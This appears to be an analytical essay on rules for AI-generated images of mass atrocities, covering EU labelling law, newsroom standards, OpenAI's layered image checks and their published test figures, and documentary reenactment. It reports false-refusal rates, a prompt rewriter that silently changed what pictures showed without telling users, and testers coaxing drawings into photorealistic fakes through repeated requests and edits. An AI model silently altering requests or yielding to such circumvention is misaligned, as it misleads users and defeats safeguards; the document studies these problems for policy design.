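The European Commission's *Article 50*, the consolidated text of the law, sets a lighter duty for deep fakes that are part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". Their makers must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so work whose nature might be unclear to the audience does not qualify. If a deep fake is both informative and creative, the Commission treats it as informative. A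 documentary about the Armenian genocide that included a generated deportation scene would therefore usually need the ordinary label, while a feature film could disclose the scene more discreetly.

By December 2026 all the main duties for generated images were in force:

| Duty | Who must act | Which images | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | Providers, the companies that offer generators | Any style, with exceptions such as standard editing | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for generators already on the market |
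| Visible label | Deployers, who use AI for more than personal purposes | Deep fakes generated since 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Less obtrusive disclosure | Deployers | Deep fakes in evidently artistic or fictional works | 2 August 2026 |

The law requires the technical mark on both realistic images and ordinary charcoal drawings. The only difference is that realistic images also need a visible label.

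A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories must put the icon or label where people will notice it under normal conditions, and embed it in the content itself unless the website or app can display it on top. The Commission offers an optional EU icon in three variants. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the code adequate in July, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Providers still have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across systems.

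The effect on Facebook is less certain. People who post generated pictures for purely personal reasons do not have to label them. Pages that make money from engagement would find it harder to call their posts personal, and the law also applies to people outside the EU who post deep fakes on the open internet and foresee that Europeans will see them. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, but a regulator seems unlikely to collect much from a small creator in Pakistan. The law also does not require labels on anything generated before 2 August 2026, which exempts nearly all of Possin's sample.

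### Platforms and newsrooms

Platforms have used similar tests for longer. In March 2024 YouTube began requiring creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that viewers could easily mistake for a real person, place or event. Clearly unrealistic content, such as animation, is exempt. TikTok began requiring labels on realistic AI-generated content in 2023. The German memorials go further in their open letter and ask for labels on drawings too.

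The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent markings on fakes that appear authentic as one possible measure. The European Commission points out that this covers fakes made with any tool, so it would include a camp photograph altered by hand. Unlike Article 50, it applies to the company that displays the picture, not the person who made it.

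Newsrooms worked out their rules before anyone could generate a picture from a prompt. *So Far, A.I.-Generated Images of Current Events Seem Rare in News Stories*, a November 2023 post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, collected several of them. The Associated Press had the plainest test of style, which was that a graphic based on photographs "must not result in an image that looks like a photograph". NPR, the American public broadcaster, required a fictional image that included photographs to be recognisable as an illustration and explained in its caption. The BBC focused more on likely deception and barred digital manipulation that distorted the meaning of events or seriously misled audiences. The *New York Times* required any image presented as showing reality to be genuine "in every way".

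A newsroom can apply a strict rule about style more easily than an image generator can, because its journalists know the article and write the caption, and its editor can ask for a different picture. Its readers also expect its photographs to be real, and the rule protects that expectation.

Pixel Envy found that the rules mostly held. Its search for uses of popular generated images from Adobe's stock library found no high-profile publisher presenting one as a news photograph. The blog's author first suggested that Adobe ban photorealistic images presented as depicting real events, but became less sure after seeing small businesses use generated images of firefighters to commemorate September 11. People in a real photograph may not want to be associated with a catastrophe forever, and using a picture of someone who never existed avoids this. The same argument could apply to a naked prisoner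 in a camp photograph, though it is weaker where denial of the atrocity is a serious risk.

Some criminal law also depends on whether an image looks like a photograph. England's Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent images of children that appear to be photographs, while a separate offence covers drawings.

The table applies several of these rules to two pictures. One is a charcoal drawing of a mass shooting with visible blood. The other is a photorealistic black-and-white image of a roll call, with no blood, which someone posts publicly without saying that AI made it.

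| Rule | Main test | Charcoal shooting | Photorealistic roll call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, violence policy of March 2025 | Style, gore and context | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Google, Gemini guidelines | Subject and purpose | Depends on whether it is gratuitous | Allowed |
| Midjourney, gore rule | Subject | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Midjourney, rule on misleading people | Intention to deceive | Allowed | Forbidden if the user means to mislead |
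| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Likely deception | No visible label | Visible label |
| Associated Press, graphics rule | Style | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Proposed rule | Style or likely deception, depending on the wording | Allowed | Refused |

The generator companies' rules on violence would allow the more deceptive of the two pictures. Only the newsroom rule gives the same result as the proposed rule for both pictures, and it was never meant for the general public.

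### Two drafts of the atrocity rule

The proposed rule mixes style with likely deception. Drafting it separately for each shows where the two disagree.

The style draft could read:

> The generator depicts documented mass atrocities only in a visibly drawn, painted or otherwise stylised form. It refuses to make any photorealistic image of them, whatever the label or purpose.

The deception draft could read:

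> The generator depicts documented mass atrocities in any style, but refuses any image that a viewer could mistake for a record made at the time if it appeared without its caption.

Suppose a museum asks an image generator for a sharp colour picture of a street in Kharkiv in 1933. Starving people have collapsed on the pavement, and a present-day schoolgirl in headphones stands among them, looking down at one of them. The style draft would prohibit this picture because it is photorealistic, but the deception draft would allow it because nobody could mistake it for a photograph taken in 1933.

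But anyone can crop out the girl. What remains could pass for a colourised photograph of the famine, and very few genuine ones exist for comparison. The deception draft therefore needs to state whether it covers only the picture as generated or also an easily cropped version. If it covers the crop, the museum's request is refused under both drafts. The Commission's approach of considering only the foreseeable audience would suit a museum that controls where its pictures appear, but a company with millions of anonymous users can foresee almost any audience.

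Conversely, the style draft allows some images that the deception draft forbids, such as a generated charcoal sketch that could pass as a prisoner's own drawing.

The style draft is simpler to explain to users, and a company can apply it without predicting what viewers will believe. But it blocks some pictures that would fool nobody and allows some drawings that would fool people. The deception draft is closer to the reason for having a rule, but it gives a company more room to make excuses, because the company itself estimates what people "could take for a record".

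A company could combine them by refusing photorealistic pictures unless something throughout the scene shows that no camera recorded it, and by refusing drawings made to pass as work from the period. The schoolgirl would not be enough, because she occupies one corner of the street and could be cropped out. If everyone on the pavement wore modern clothes, no crop would leave a convincing photograph of 1933, so the company could allow the museum's picture.

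## How an image generator would enforce the line

Software would have to apply either draft of the rule, usually within seconds and without a person reading the request. Companies already check prompts and finished pictures for violence, nudity and hate, and would probably add a rule about atrocity images to those checks. How well it worked would depend on how much each check could detect about a picture's subject, style and purpose.

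### The stages a request passes through

OpenAI describes how ChatGPT Images 2.5, which it released in September 2026, checks requests and images. A language model first reads the request and refuses it if it violates a policy. A second model, which can interpret both text and pictures, then examines the prompt and anything the user has uploaded. If the request passes both checks, the generator makes the image. In the last check, the output monitor, the second model examines the image, and the user sees it only if it complies with the policies.

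The proposed rule would add a step, the offer of an illustration in place of a refusal.

| Stage | Subject | Style | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | What the user names or describes | What the user asks for, which is often nothing | What the user claims |
| Offer of an illustration | Nothing new | The company chooses it | Nothing new |
| Check on uploads | The scene, and perhaps the exact photograph | Whether the upload looks like a photograph | A hint, from comparing the upload with the requested change |
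| Generation | What the model associates with the words | What the prompt or the model's defaults produce | Nothing |
| Output monitor | What is visible, plus the prompt | The actual look of the picture | What the prompt revealed |

None of these stages can see the caption that the user will add later.

The prompt check works best when users state plainly what they want. A request for Jews arriving at Birkenau in 1944 is easy to classify, but a request for a crowd beside a goods wagon could describe many different scenes. Style is harder to check because a date alone can produce a monochrome photograph, as the HistVis images showed. A check that looked for words like "photorealistic" would miss those requests. It would be safer to add a drawn style to every atrocity request that doesn't specify one.

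In March 2025 OpenAI was comparing every uploaded image with a database of known child abuse material and rejecting confirmed matches. A company could similarly compare uploads with a catalogue of atrocity photographs to recognise a deportation picture even when the prompt only asks to remove a man on the left.

The output monitor is the only stage with access to the finished picture, so it has to assess whether the picture shows a documented atrocity and whether a viewer could take it for a record. It can be easy to tell that a picture looks like a record but hard to tell what it shows. A grainy black-and-white picture of thin men in a yard might show camp prisoners, famine victims or extras in a film.

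### Offering a drawing instead of refusing

ChatGPT already does this for some election images. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* explains that requests for images of election interference, or images that may discourage voting, now produce stylised illustrations instead of photorealistic pictures. OpenAI wants to reduce the risk that someone mistakes an imagined scene "for documentary evidence". This is the closest working precedent for the atrocity rule, and a company could adapt it by changing little more than the subject.

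The approach replaced a stricter one. In August 2024, ChatGPT refused when Michigan Public (2024) asked for a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) describes an October 2026 request for an explicitly photorealistic image of a similar scene. ChatGPT returned a drawing, and a second request for realism produced a better drawing.

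Other testers had mixed results. Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue* summarises trials by the American site CNET and the French site Next. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT usa i cartoon per limitare i deepfake AI sulle elezioni* describes an Italian trial.

| Tester | Scene | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide | Ballots stuffed into an American drop box | Stayed a drawing |
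| CNET | Immigration agents outside a polling station | Stayed a drawing |
| CNET | Voting machine recording the wrong choice | No photorealistic image |
| Punto Informatico | Voting machine recording the wrong choice | Drawing, then photorealistic after repeated requests |
| Next | French riot police blocking a polling station | Stayed a drawing |
| Next | Official stuffing a ballot box in a French town hall | Drawing, then photorealistic on request |

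CNET and Punto Informatico asked for nearly the same scene and got opposite results. Punto Informatico wondered whether the user's location mattered, since Italy had no election coming up. A few informal trials can't establish a failure rate, but they show that the same policy can work for one user and fail for another.

Switching to a drawing can also change what the picture shows. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* reports on a study of 4,800 images from DALL·E 3. GPT-4 silently expanded short prompts before passing them on, and 94% of the resulting pictures of dairy farms showed green pasture, even when the researchers asked what most farms look like. When they suppressed the rewriting, 96% of pig farms appeared indoors, where rich countries keep most of their pigs. The generator could draw modern farms, but the rewriting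 had prevented it from doing so.

A step that rewrites "a deportation" as "a watercolour of a deportation" could soften the scene in the same way, removing the guards or the dead without the user knowing. To avoid this, a company would have to change only the style and tell the user it had done so. According to the researchers, OpenAI did not tell ChatGPT users about the earlier rewriting.

### OpenAI's test results

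OpenAI has published three sets of results that suggest how reliable such checks are, but none of them tested the atrocity rule. A bloodless fake of a camp roll call could have counted as safe in any of the tests for violence.

In March 2025 OpenAI gave its system two scores between 0 and 1. One measured how well it avoided producing images that violated policy, and the other how well it avoided false refusals, meaning refusals of requests that the policy allowed. The company tested the system with and without refusals by the chat model, the part of ChatGPT that talks to the user and can decline to start the generator. These are the results for violent, abusive and hateful imagery:

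| Test requests | Checks in use | Avoiding unsafe images | Avoiding false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,266 from human testers | Prompt and output blocking | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| 1,266 from human testers | The same, plus chat model refusals | 0.952 | 0.795 |
| 1,627 generated automatically | Prompt and output blocking | 0.959 | 0.889 |
| 1,627 generated automatically | The same, plus chat model refusals | 0.968 | 0.821 |

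On the human testers' requests, the extra layer cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised false refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. One extremist poster may do more harm than several refused worksheets, but judging by OpenAI's figures, a cautious chat model would probably turn away many people with legitimate requests.

Everyday users would notice this much less. On a separate set of requests resembling real traffic across all safety categories, chat model refusals lowered the score for avoiding false refusals only from 0.996 to 0.993. Requests about atrocities are probably closer to the hard cases, because they include bodies, weapons and swastikas for good reasons. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of false refusals by image generators, has a category for prompts about death, violence and injury, and a company could build a similar test for the atrocity rule.

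By April 2026 OpenAI was reporting how much each check contributed. Its testers generated 3,112 pictures with ChatGPT Images 2.0, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 (22.0%) violated policy. The check on the image caught 598 of these (87.3%). The prompt check alone would have caught 529, including 60 that the image check missed. Together the two checks caught 658 (96.1%), and the remaining 27 would have reached the user.

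Images 2.0 also had a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI had trained it to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, which is close to what the atrocity rule needs. In this mode, 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) violated policy, a smaller share than in the standard mode. But the two checks missed 58 of those 464 (12.5%), compared with 3.9% in the standard mode. The two modes therefore ended up almost level, with violating images that escaped both checks making up a little under 1% of everything generated.

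In September 2026 OpenAI tested the two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. The prompts were again attempts to get forbidden images:

| Policy | Model | Safe image | Unsafe image blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violence and gore | Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
| Violence and gore | Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |
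| Hate | Sunburst | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Hate | Flare | 89.5% | 10.1% | 0.36% |
| Hate | Images 2.0 | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | Sunburst | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Extremism | Flare | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Extremism | Images 2.0 | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.56% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the apparent improvement from 2.56% to zero comes from a single picture. OpenAI has released a newer version, Images 2.6, which IBTimes UK dates to 4 November.

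Neither of the 2026 documents reports false refusals. A system that refused every request would get the best possible score, zero, in the last column, so the recent figures give little indication of how often a teacher or a museum would be wrongly refused.

### How many illustrations a filter would block

The closest published test of a style filter comes from the safeguards for children in OpenAI's March 2025 document. The company had built a classifier that sorted uploaded images by whether they showed a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or no photorealistic person. It tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images, 2,033 of which showed a photorealistic person. The classifier flagged 99% of those 2,033 images (its recall), and 90.5% of the images it flagged did show a photorealistic person (its precision).

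OpenAI does not state how often the classifier flagged drawings and other non-photorealistic images, but these numbers allow an estimate:

- Correctly flagged: 0.99 × 2,033 ≈ 2,013
- Flagged in total: 2,013 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 2,224
- Wrongly flagged: 2,224 − 2,013 ≈ 211
- Non-photorealistic images in the test: 4,000 − 2,033 = 1,967
- Share of these wrongly flagged: 211 ÷ 1,967 ≈ 11%

Suppose a company runs this classifier on 1,000 finished atrocity images, of which 100 are photorealistic and 900 are illustrations. It blocks 99 of the photorealistic images and about 97 of the illustrations, so the rule allows almost half of the images it blocks.

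The result depends heavily on how many photorealistic images reach the filter:

| Photorealistic images per 1,000 | Caught | Illustrations wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | 106 | 91% |
| 100 | 99 | 97 | 49% |
| 500 | 495 | 54 | 10% |

As the earlier stages get better at turning requests into drawings, a larger share of the filter's blocks will be mistakes. A company could make the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then catch fewer fakes.

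The calculation treats "close to 4,000" as exactly 4,000, uses an invented share of photorealistic images, and assumes that a classifier for uploads would make the same errors on generated pictures of atrocities. Charcoal sketches might be easier for the classifier than the images OpenAI used, and detailed oil paintings might be harder. The classifier looked only for people, so it would not flag an empty gas chamber. OpenAI planned to improve it, and a current version may make fewer mistakes.

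The mistakes matter more if the system refuses the request, because 97 users then get nothing. If it redraws the picture in a plainer style instead, those users lose a few seconds and perhaps some detail.

### A teacher, a film maker and a content farm

A history teacher asks for "Armenian families walking through the desert in 1915, for a worksheet". The prompt check detects a reference to the deportations but no requested style, so the system specifies an ink drawing and displays the reason. The output monitor confirms that the result is visibly drawn and does not imitate a sketch from the period. The teacher gets an illustration within a minute and probably loses nothing by not having a photorealistic image. The most likely failure is that the system wrongly refuses because the drawing includes a body beside the road. The teacher may then search the web instead and find images of the crucified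 women from *Auction of Souls*.

A filmmaker making a drama about the famine in Kharkiv uploads a photograph of actors lying on a set and asks the generator to extend the street and match the look of a 1933 newsreel. The upload check can detect starving people and a photographic style, but nothing in the picture proves that the people are actors. Both drafts of the rule forbid the finished frame because it would pass as a photograph of the famine.

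An illustration would suit the film maker's storyboard but not the film itself. That would be a loss, because the cinema audience would know it was watching a drama and wouldn't mistake photorealistic images for a historical record. A company could exempt productions it had checked, but someone would have to check them, and the rule would no longer apply regardless of the requester's purpose.

A content farm might ask for an old photograph of a smiling boy of about eight. The prompt mentions no atrocity, and a novelist or a family historian could have typed it, so the generator would make a monochrome portrait and the output monitor would approve it. The content farm could then add the name of a Holocaust survivor, as spammers did with the fake portrait of Peter Kraus that Summers investigated. The rule would be much more likely to block a picture of prisoners in striped uniforms behind barbed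 wire, but some content farms might respond by posting more portraits.

The teacher describes the subject honestly and meets the rule at the first stage, while the content farm may never meet it at all.

An account's history reveals more than any single prompt. The Facebook pages that Provereno examined were posting more vintage portraits than most family historians would need. OpenAI already uses automated systems and people to review past conversations for signs of biological misuse, and suspends some accounts where it finds a pattern. A similar review could find a content farm, but only after the farm had made many pictures, and the company would also have to watch ordinary users' requests more closely.

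### What testers have obtained from Google and OpenAI

Journalists have tested Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that Google released in November 2025, with prompts about historical tragedies. The Verge's *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* describes using the free version to request images of an aeroplane hitting the Twin Towers and a gunman hidden at Dealey Plaza, where President Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. The generator produced cartoon and photorealistic versions of both without resistance. Without being asked, it added film grain, period clothes, old cars and the dates of the events, although the prompts had mentioned neither 9/11 nor Kennedy.

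A model that can add the right date to an unnamed event has most of the knowledge a prompt check needs. Google's problem here was therefore more likely the lack of a rule for acting on that knowledge than a failure to recognize the event.

The Verge also obtained images of Pikachu at the Tiananmen Square massacre and Donald Duck on the London Underground during the 2005 bombings. None of the images showed blood. The proposed rule would have blocked the photorealistic image of the Twin Towers if it counted a terrorist attack as a mass atrocity, but it would have allowed the image of Pikachu. The rule probably would not cover the image of the gunman, because the murder of one president is not a mass atrocity, even though that image is the kind of false evidence the rule is meant to prevent.

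PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* tested the same generator on famous photographs. The generator's version of *Migrant Mother*, Dorothea Lange's portrait of a destitute woman with her children, could almost have been a second shot from the same day. Its version of *Lunch Atop a Skyscraper* had some distorted faces, but also small film scratches and the edge of a negative. An imitation of the Auschwitz Album might look just as convincing, although PetaPixel did not try one.

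In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (December 2025) reported a larger test for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They prompted Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims about health, politics, the Middle East, brands and Russian propaganda, and it illustrated all 30 at the first attempt. For three of them, it added plausible details that were not in the prompt, such as a real news presenter. When they asked Google's chatbot Gemini about its guardrails, it described protections against false information on several topics, including historical events, but a chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence of what the system will block.

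None of the 30 claims concerned a past atrocity, and Google may have changed its filters since.

Tests from late 2026 suggest that the problem extends across companies and years. In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated their spring tests on six generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, 2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that NewsGuard asked ChatGPT Images 2.5 for compromising pictures of 20 congressional candidates and got 16 of them. One showed Ashley Hinson, a Republican running for the Senate in Iowa, at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that they ever met.

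At about the same time, ChatGPT was turning requests for pictures of election fraud into cartoons. Infobae suggests that the results differed because NewsGuard had asked for real people by name. The stylisation policy covers election interference, which a picture of a candidate at a party does not show. An atrocity rule would likewise miss a picture of an invented birthday for a child whom the Nazis murdered, because the picture would not show an atrocity.

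A further NewsGuard test, *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026), published by early December 2026, found that ChatGPT's new generator readily makes fake front pages of real newspapers. A fake front page dated 1933 could mislead people about the Ukrainian famine as effectively as a fake photograph. The style draft might allow one that contained no photograph, but the deception draft would forbid it as a false record from the time.

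### Edits that turn a drawing into a photograph

If a rule allows illustrations, users can start from one to make a photorealistic fake. An illustration of a deportation already contains the composition, the clothes and the crowd, so a user can then ask the generator to make it look real without mentioning the atrocity. The election trials by Next and Punto Informatico each began with an allowed drawing and ended with a photorealistic image.

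Better editing tools make it easier to turn an illustration into a photorealistic image. Images 2.5 lets users change a picture's style while keeping more of its details, and it can generate an image from a sketch. OpenAI presents both as useful features, and they are useful to a designer working from a drawing of a chair, for example. The company also introduced a check that analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together to identify malicious edits. To enforce the atrocity rule, such a check would have to identify the subject from the drawing and the new style from the prompt, because the problem can't be detected from either one alone.

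The system could also apply the restriction throughout a conversation. Once it had classified a scene as an atrocity, it would refuse any later request to make the scene photorealistic, however the user worded it. The restriction would not carry over to a new conversation, but the output monitor might still catch the finished picture. The monitor should therefore judge every image by the same standard, including edits of approved pictures.

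No company can control what happens to the drawing after the user downloads it. The user may turn it into a photorealistic image with another company's generator, and each company would have handled a request that looked acceptable on its own. Users can also evade filters in other ways, and developers acknowledge this by continuing to test them.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these checks depend on a company controlling access to the generator. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The person running it decides whether to use a prompt check or an output monitor, and somebody who wants a fake photograph has no reason to use either.

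In OpenAI's April 2026 figures, 22% of the pictures the standard mode made from hostile prompts violated policy, before checks removed most of those violations. Much of the protection therefore came from software around the generator, which does not come with a downloaded model. Training can make the model itself less likely to produce such pictures, as the lower rate in thinking mode suggests, but people who have the weights can retrain it.

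The HistVis study's monochrome photographs and the camp scenes that democ. researchers made with Stable Diffusion show that open models can already do the basic task. A rule in ChatGPT or Gemini would not affect copies of these models that people have already downloaded.

The rule would still make fakes less convenient to produce, and some creators earn so little from them that they would switch to drawings or another subject. However, one instructional video about an unrestricted model could lead many of them to make fakes again. A committed denier who wants a particular false picture has more reason to work around the rule. The rule would probably be most reliable at preventing accidental fakes, such as a realistic classroom picture of the 1915 deportations that loses its caption and gets shared on Facebook as a photograph.

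## How documentary makers mark a reconstruction

Documentary makers have filmed staged scenes for about a century, so they are familiar with the problem of a realistic picture that loses its caption. A reenactment, which is a reconstruction that people perform for a camera, usually looks as real as the rest of the film. In *Nanook of the North* (1922), Robert Flaherty filmed an Inuit family inside an igloo with one side missing, because his camera needed the light, without disclosing this in the film. Today documentary makers generally accept reenactment as long as the audience can tell that a scene is reenacted. If that works for films, it is an argument for labelling photorealistic pictures of atrocities instead of refusing to make them.

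### What a copied frame keeps

Filmmakers have many ways to show that a scene is staged, and often use several at once. Most of these methods depend on sound, movement or contrast with the scenes before and after, which are lost when someone copies a single frame.

| Signal | What remains in a copied frame |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start or end, or in the credits | Nothing |
| Narration, or a person on screen admitting the staging | Nothing, unless subtitles repeat it |
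| Slow motion | Nothing |
| Caption at the bottom of the screen | The words, if they were showing at that moment and nobody crops them |
| Small mark in a corner throughout the scene | The mark, until somebody crops it |
| Change of picture shape, or a border | Perhaps the border, but no other scene for comparison |
| Change of colour or film stock | The colour, but no other scene for comparison |
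| Well-known actor | A face that some viewers recognise |
| Visible set, crew or modern object | Whatever is in the shot, unless somebody crops it |
| Animation, models or puppets | Nearly everything |

Marking a reconstruction with a change of colour can make its images more misleading outside the film. NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries* suggests a shift into sepia as one way to mark AI-generated scenes. Viewers of a colour documentary would notice the shift, but a frame copied from the sepia scene would look more like an old photograph than the same frame in colour. Steven Spielberg shot most of *Schindler's List* (1993) in black and white, which also makes its stills look more like old photographs.

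*The problem with Auschwitz-Birkenau's new digital camp replica* (Baker) notes in a caption that photographers took some pictures of the liberation of Auschwitz a few weeks afterwards, at a reenactment for the press. For eighty years, viewers have been unable to tell which ones by looking, because the camp, the period and the film stock are all genuine.

People can also keep sharing a frame after the film is no longer shown. According to Michelle Tusan, a historian who has compared films about the Armenian genocide, the British Foreign Office made the distributor of *Auction of Souls* cut the crucifixion scene. Stills of the crucified women continue to circulate on Facebook.

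Tusan also describes *Intent to Destroy* (2017), a documentary about the shooting of *The Promise*, a feature film set during the same genocide. It combines archival photographs and interviews with scenes from the set that show how a film crew stages a massacre, so the artifice is hard to miss. On its own, a frame that includes the crew would still reveal the staging, but a close-up of the actors might not.

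### Reenactment as a way to examine evidence

Errol Morris, an American director, has made the best-known case for reenactment. *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) concerns the murder of a Dallas police officer, Robert Wood, during a traffic stop in 1976. A jury convicted Randall Adams, mostly on the word of a teenager who had been with him that day and of people who said they had driven past. Adams left prison in 1989. Morris restaged the shooting repeatedly, following a different account each time. The versions contradict one another, so viewers cannot take them all as a record of what happened and start to compare the witnesses.

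In essays for the *New York Times* in 2008, Morris argued that reenactment can direct attention to a detail that matters. One shot in the film shows a milkshake flying in slow motion. It belonged to Wood's partner, and where it landed bears on whether she was standing outside the patrol car, as procedure required, or still sitting inside.

In *Documentary Reenactment and the Fantasmatic Subject* (2008), the film theorist Bill Nichols argues that a reenactment lacks the physical link to the event that a photograph taken at the time has, so viewers must recognise it as a reenactment. If they mistake it for footage of the event, the filmmaker has deceived them, however accurate the scene is. Nichols distinguishes several kinds of reenactment, from realistic dramatisation to openly stylised scenes, and the realistic kind is the easiest to mistake for a record.

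Morris and Nichols disagree less than it may seem, because Morris's method also fails if a viewer thinks a camera was present at the murder. But Morris's defence depends on his scenes testing particular statements, which generated pictures usually don't do. A crew that restages a shooting has to decide where the car stood and what a passing driver could have seen, and may find that a witness's story is physically impossible. An image generator will draw the impossible version without difficulty, and the person who asked for it may never notice the error.

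Reenactment has also produced evidence about atrocities. In *S-21: The Khmer Rouge Killing Machine* (2003), the Cambodian director Rithy Panh took former guards back to the prison in Phnom Penh where they had worked. One goes through his old routine in an empty cell block, shouting as if the prisoners were still there. The scene is staged, but the man, the building and his memory of the routine are real, whereas an AI-generated scene of the same prison would have none of them.

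### Lanzmann, Didi-Huberman and the four photographs

Claude Lanzmann rejected both archival pictures and reconstructions of the killing. His film *Shoah* (1985), which runs for more than nine hours, consists of interviews with survivors, perpetrators and bystanders, and footage of the places where it happened as they looked when he filmed them. He wrote in a 1994 attack on *Schindler's List* in *Le Monde* that if he had found a secret SS film of people dying in a gas chamber, he would have destroyed it.

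Claude Lanzmann allowed some staging in *Shoah*. He hired a locomotive for a man who had driven trains to Treblinka. He also hired a barber's shop for Abraham Bomba, whom the SS had forced to cut women's hair at the camp before the guards gassed them. Bomba cuts a man's hair while he talks. The setting helped him to remember, but nobody acts out what he describes.

In 2001 the Paris exhibition *Mémoire des camps* showed the four photographs that members of the Sonderkommando had secretly taken at Birkenau. The art historian Georges Didi-Huberman wrote in the catalogue that people should look at them and try to imagine what they show, because prisoners had risked their lives to get them out. Lanzmann's side replied in *Les Temps modernes*, the journal he edited. The psychoanalyst Gérard Wajcman argued that no image of the gassing exists and that these photographs, taken before and after it,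 cannot stand in for one. He thought Didi-Huberman was treating them as a fetish, something to look at to avoid facing an absence. Élisabeth Pagnoux objected that the essay invited viewers to imagine themselves as witnesses at the scene.

Didi-Huberman answered in *Images in Spite of All* (2003 in French). He agreed that the photographs are partial but denied that this makes them worthless. He thought his opponents demanded the whole truth from a photograph and then dismissed it for not providing it. Historians can learn a good deal from a partial image by comparing it with testimony, documents and other pictures, as they did to establish where the women in one of the four photographs were running.

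Much of Didi-Huberman's argument concerns cropping. Two of the photographs have a large black area around the scene because the photographer was hiding in a dark building. Earlier publishers had often cropped this area out to show the burning bodies more clearly, and somebody had retouched the faces and bodies of the women in another photograph. He objected that the black area is part of the evidence, because it shows where the photographer had to stand and how dangerous it was to take the picture.

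Nobody photographed the killing itself. For Lanzmann's side, that gap is part of the truth about the event and should stay empty. On that view the proposed rule is too permissive, because a charcoal drawing of people dying in a gas chamber fills the gap just as a photorealistic picture does. Didi-Huberman is more willing to defend images, but his defence offers little support to generated ones because it depends on a person having been there with a camera.

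Few generated pictures of the Holocaust show the inside of a gas chamber. Lanzmann's objection applies less clearly to a roll call or a train platform, because real photographs of those exist. The objection is still a serious reason for a company to treat images of the killing itself differently from images of the rest of an atrocity, and neither draft of the rule makes that distinction.

### Animation and clay figures

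Two well-known documentaries depict atrocities in forms that nobody could mistake for real footage. *Waltz with Bashir* (2008), by the Israeli director Ari Folman, follows his attempt to recover his memories of the 1982 war in Lebanon, when he was a young soldier near the massacre of Palestinians at Sabra and Shatila. Nearly all of it is animated. Folman first recorded much of the film on video, and the animators then drew it from scratch, including dreams and a hallucination that no archive could contain. In one scene, a friend tells him about an experiment in which people came to remember a childhood visit to a fairground after seeing a doctored photograph of themselves there.

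The film ends with news footage of the dead and of grieving women after the massacre. Folman has said he wanted audiences to understand that the massacre really happened. The cut is effective because the preceding hour and a half is drawn. If those scenes had been photorealistic, viewers would have found it harder to tell where the real footage began.

Rithy Panh went further from photography in *The Missing Picture* (2013), about his childhood under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. He had searched for a photograph of their killings but found none. A sculptor made small painted clay figures, which Panh arranged in model villages and labour camps. The figures do not move, and a narrator tells the story. Panh also uses the regime's propaganda films, which show cheerful, well-organised work. Although this footage is genuine, the clay scenes give a truer idea of the hunger.

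A frame from either film would still look drawn or modelled if somebody copied it without the caption, so the films are good evidence that filmmakers can treat mass murder seriously without imitating a photograph. They are weaker evidence that illustration is always enough, since both directors also needed real footage. Teachers can usually find footage of the Holocaust, but much less exists of the Ukrainian famine, and a drawing may be the only picture the class sees. Both films also work partly because the directors were telling their own stories, whereas a generated watercolour is not a witness's account.

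### What British broadcasters require

Broadcasters seldom have to use animation for reconstructions. The BBC's 2019 Editorial Guidelines allow reconstructions in factual programmes, normally if they are based on substantial and verifiable evidence. Audiences should be able to tell that they are reconstructions, for instance from a spoken or written label, slow motion, or colours altered after filming. Under the guidelines, news programmes should not normally restage current events, because viewers might mistake the result for real footage.

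Channel 4's *Viewer trust* is less strict about labels. Programme makers need one only where viewers run a real risk of not realising they are watching a reconstruction, and the look of the film can be enough to make this clear. Channel 4 expects viewers of a history programme to see that at least some stylised scenes do not date from the time. The broadcaster is stricter about observational filming. A person may walk into a room again for the camera, but if a couple repeat a row because the director missed the first one, viewers must know that it is a repeat.

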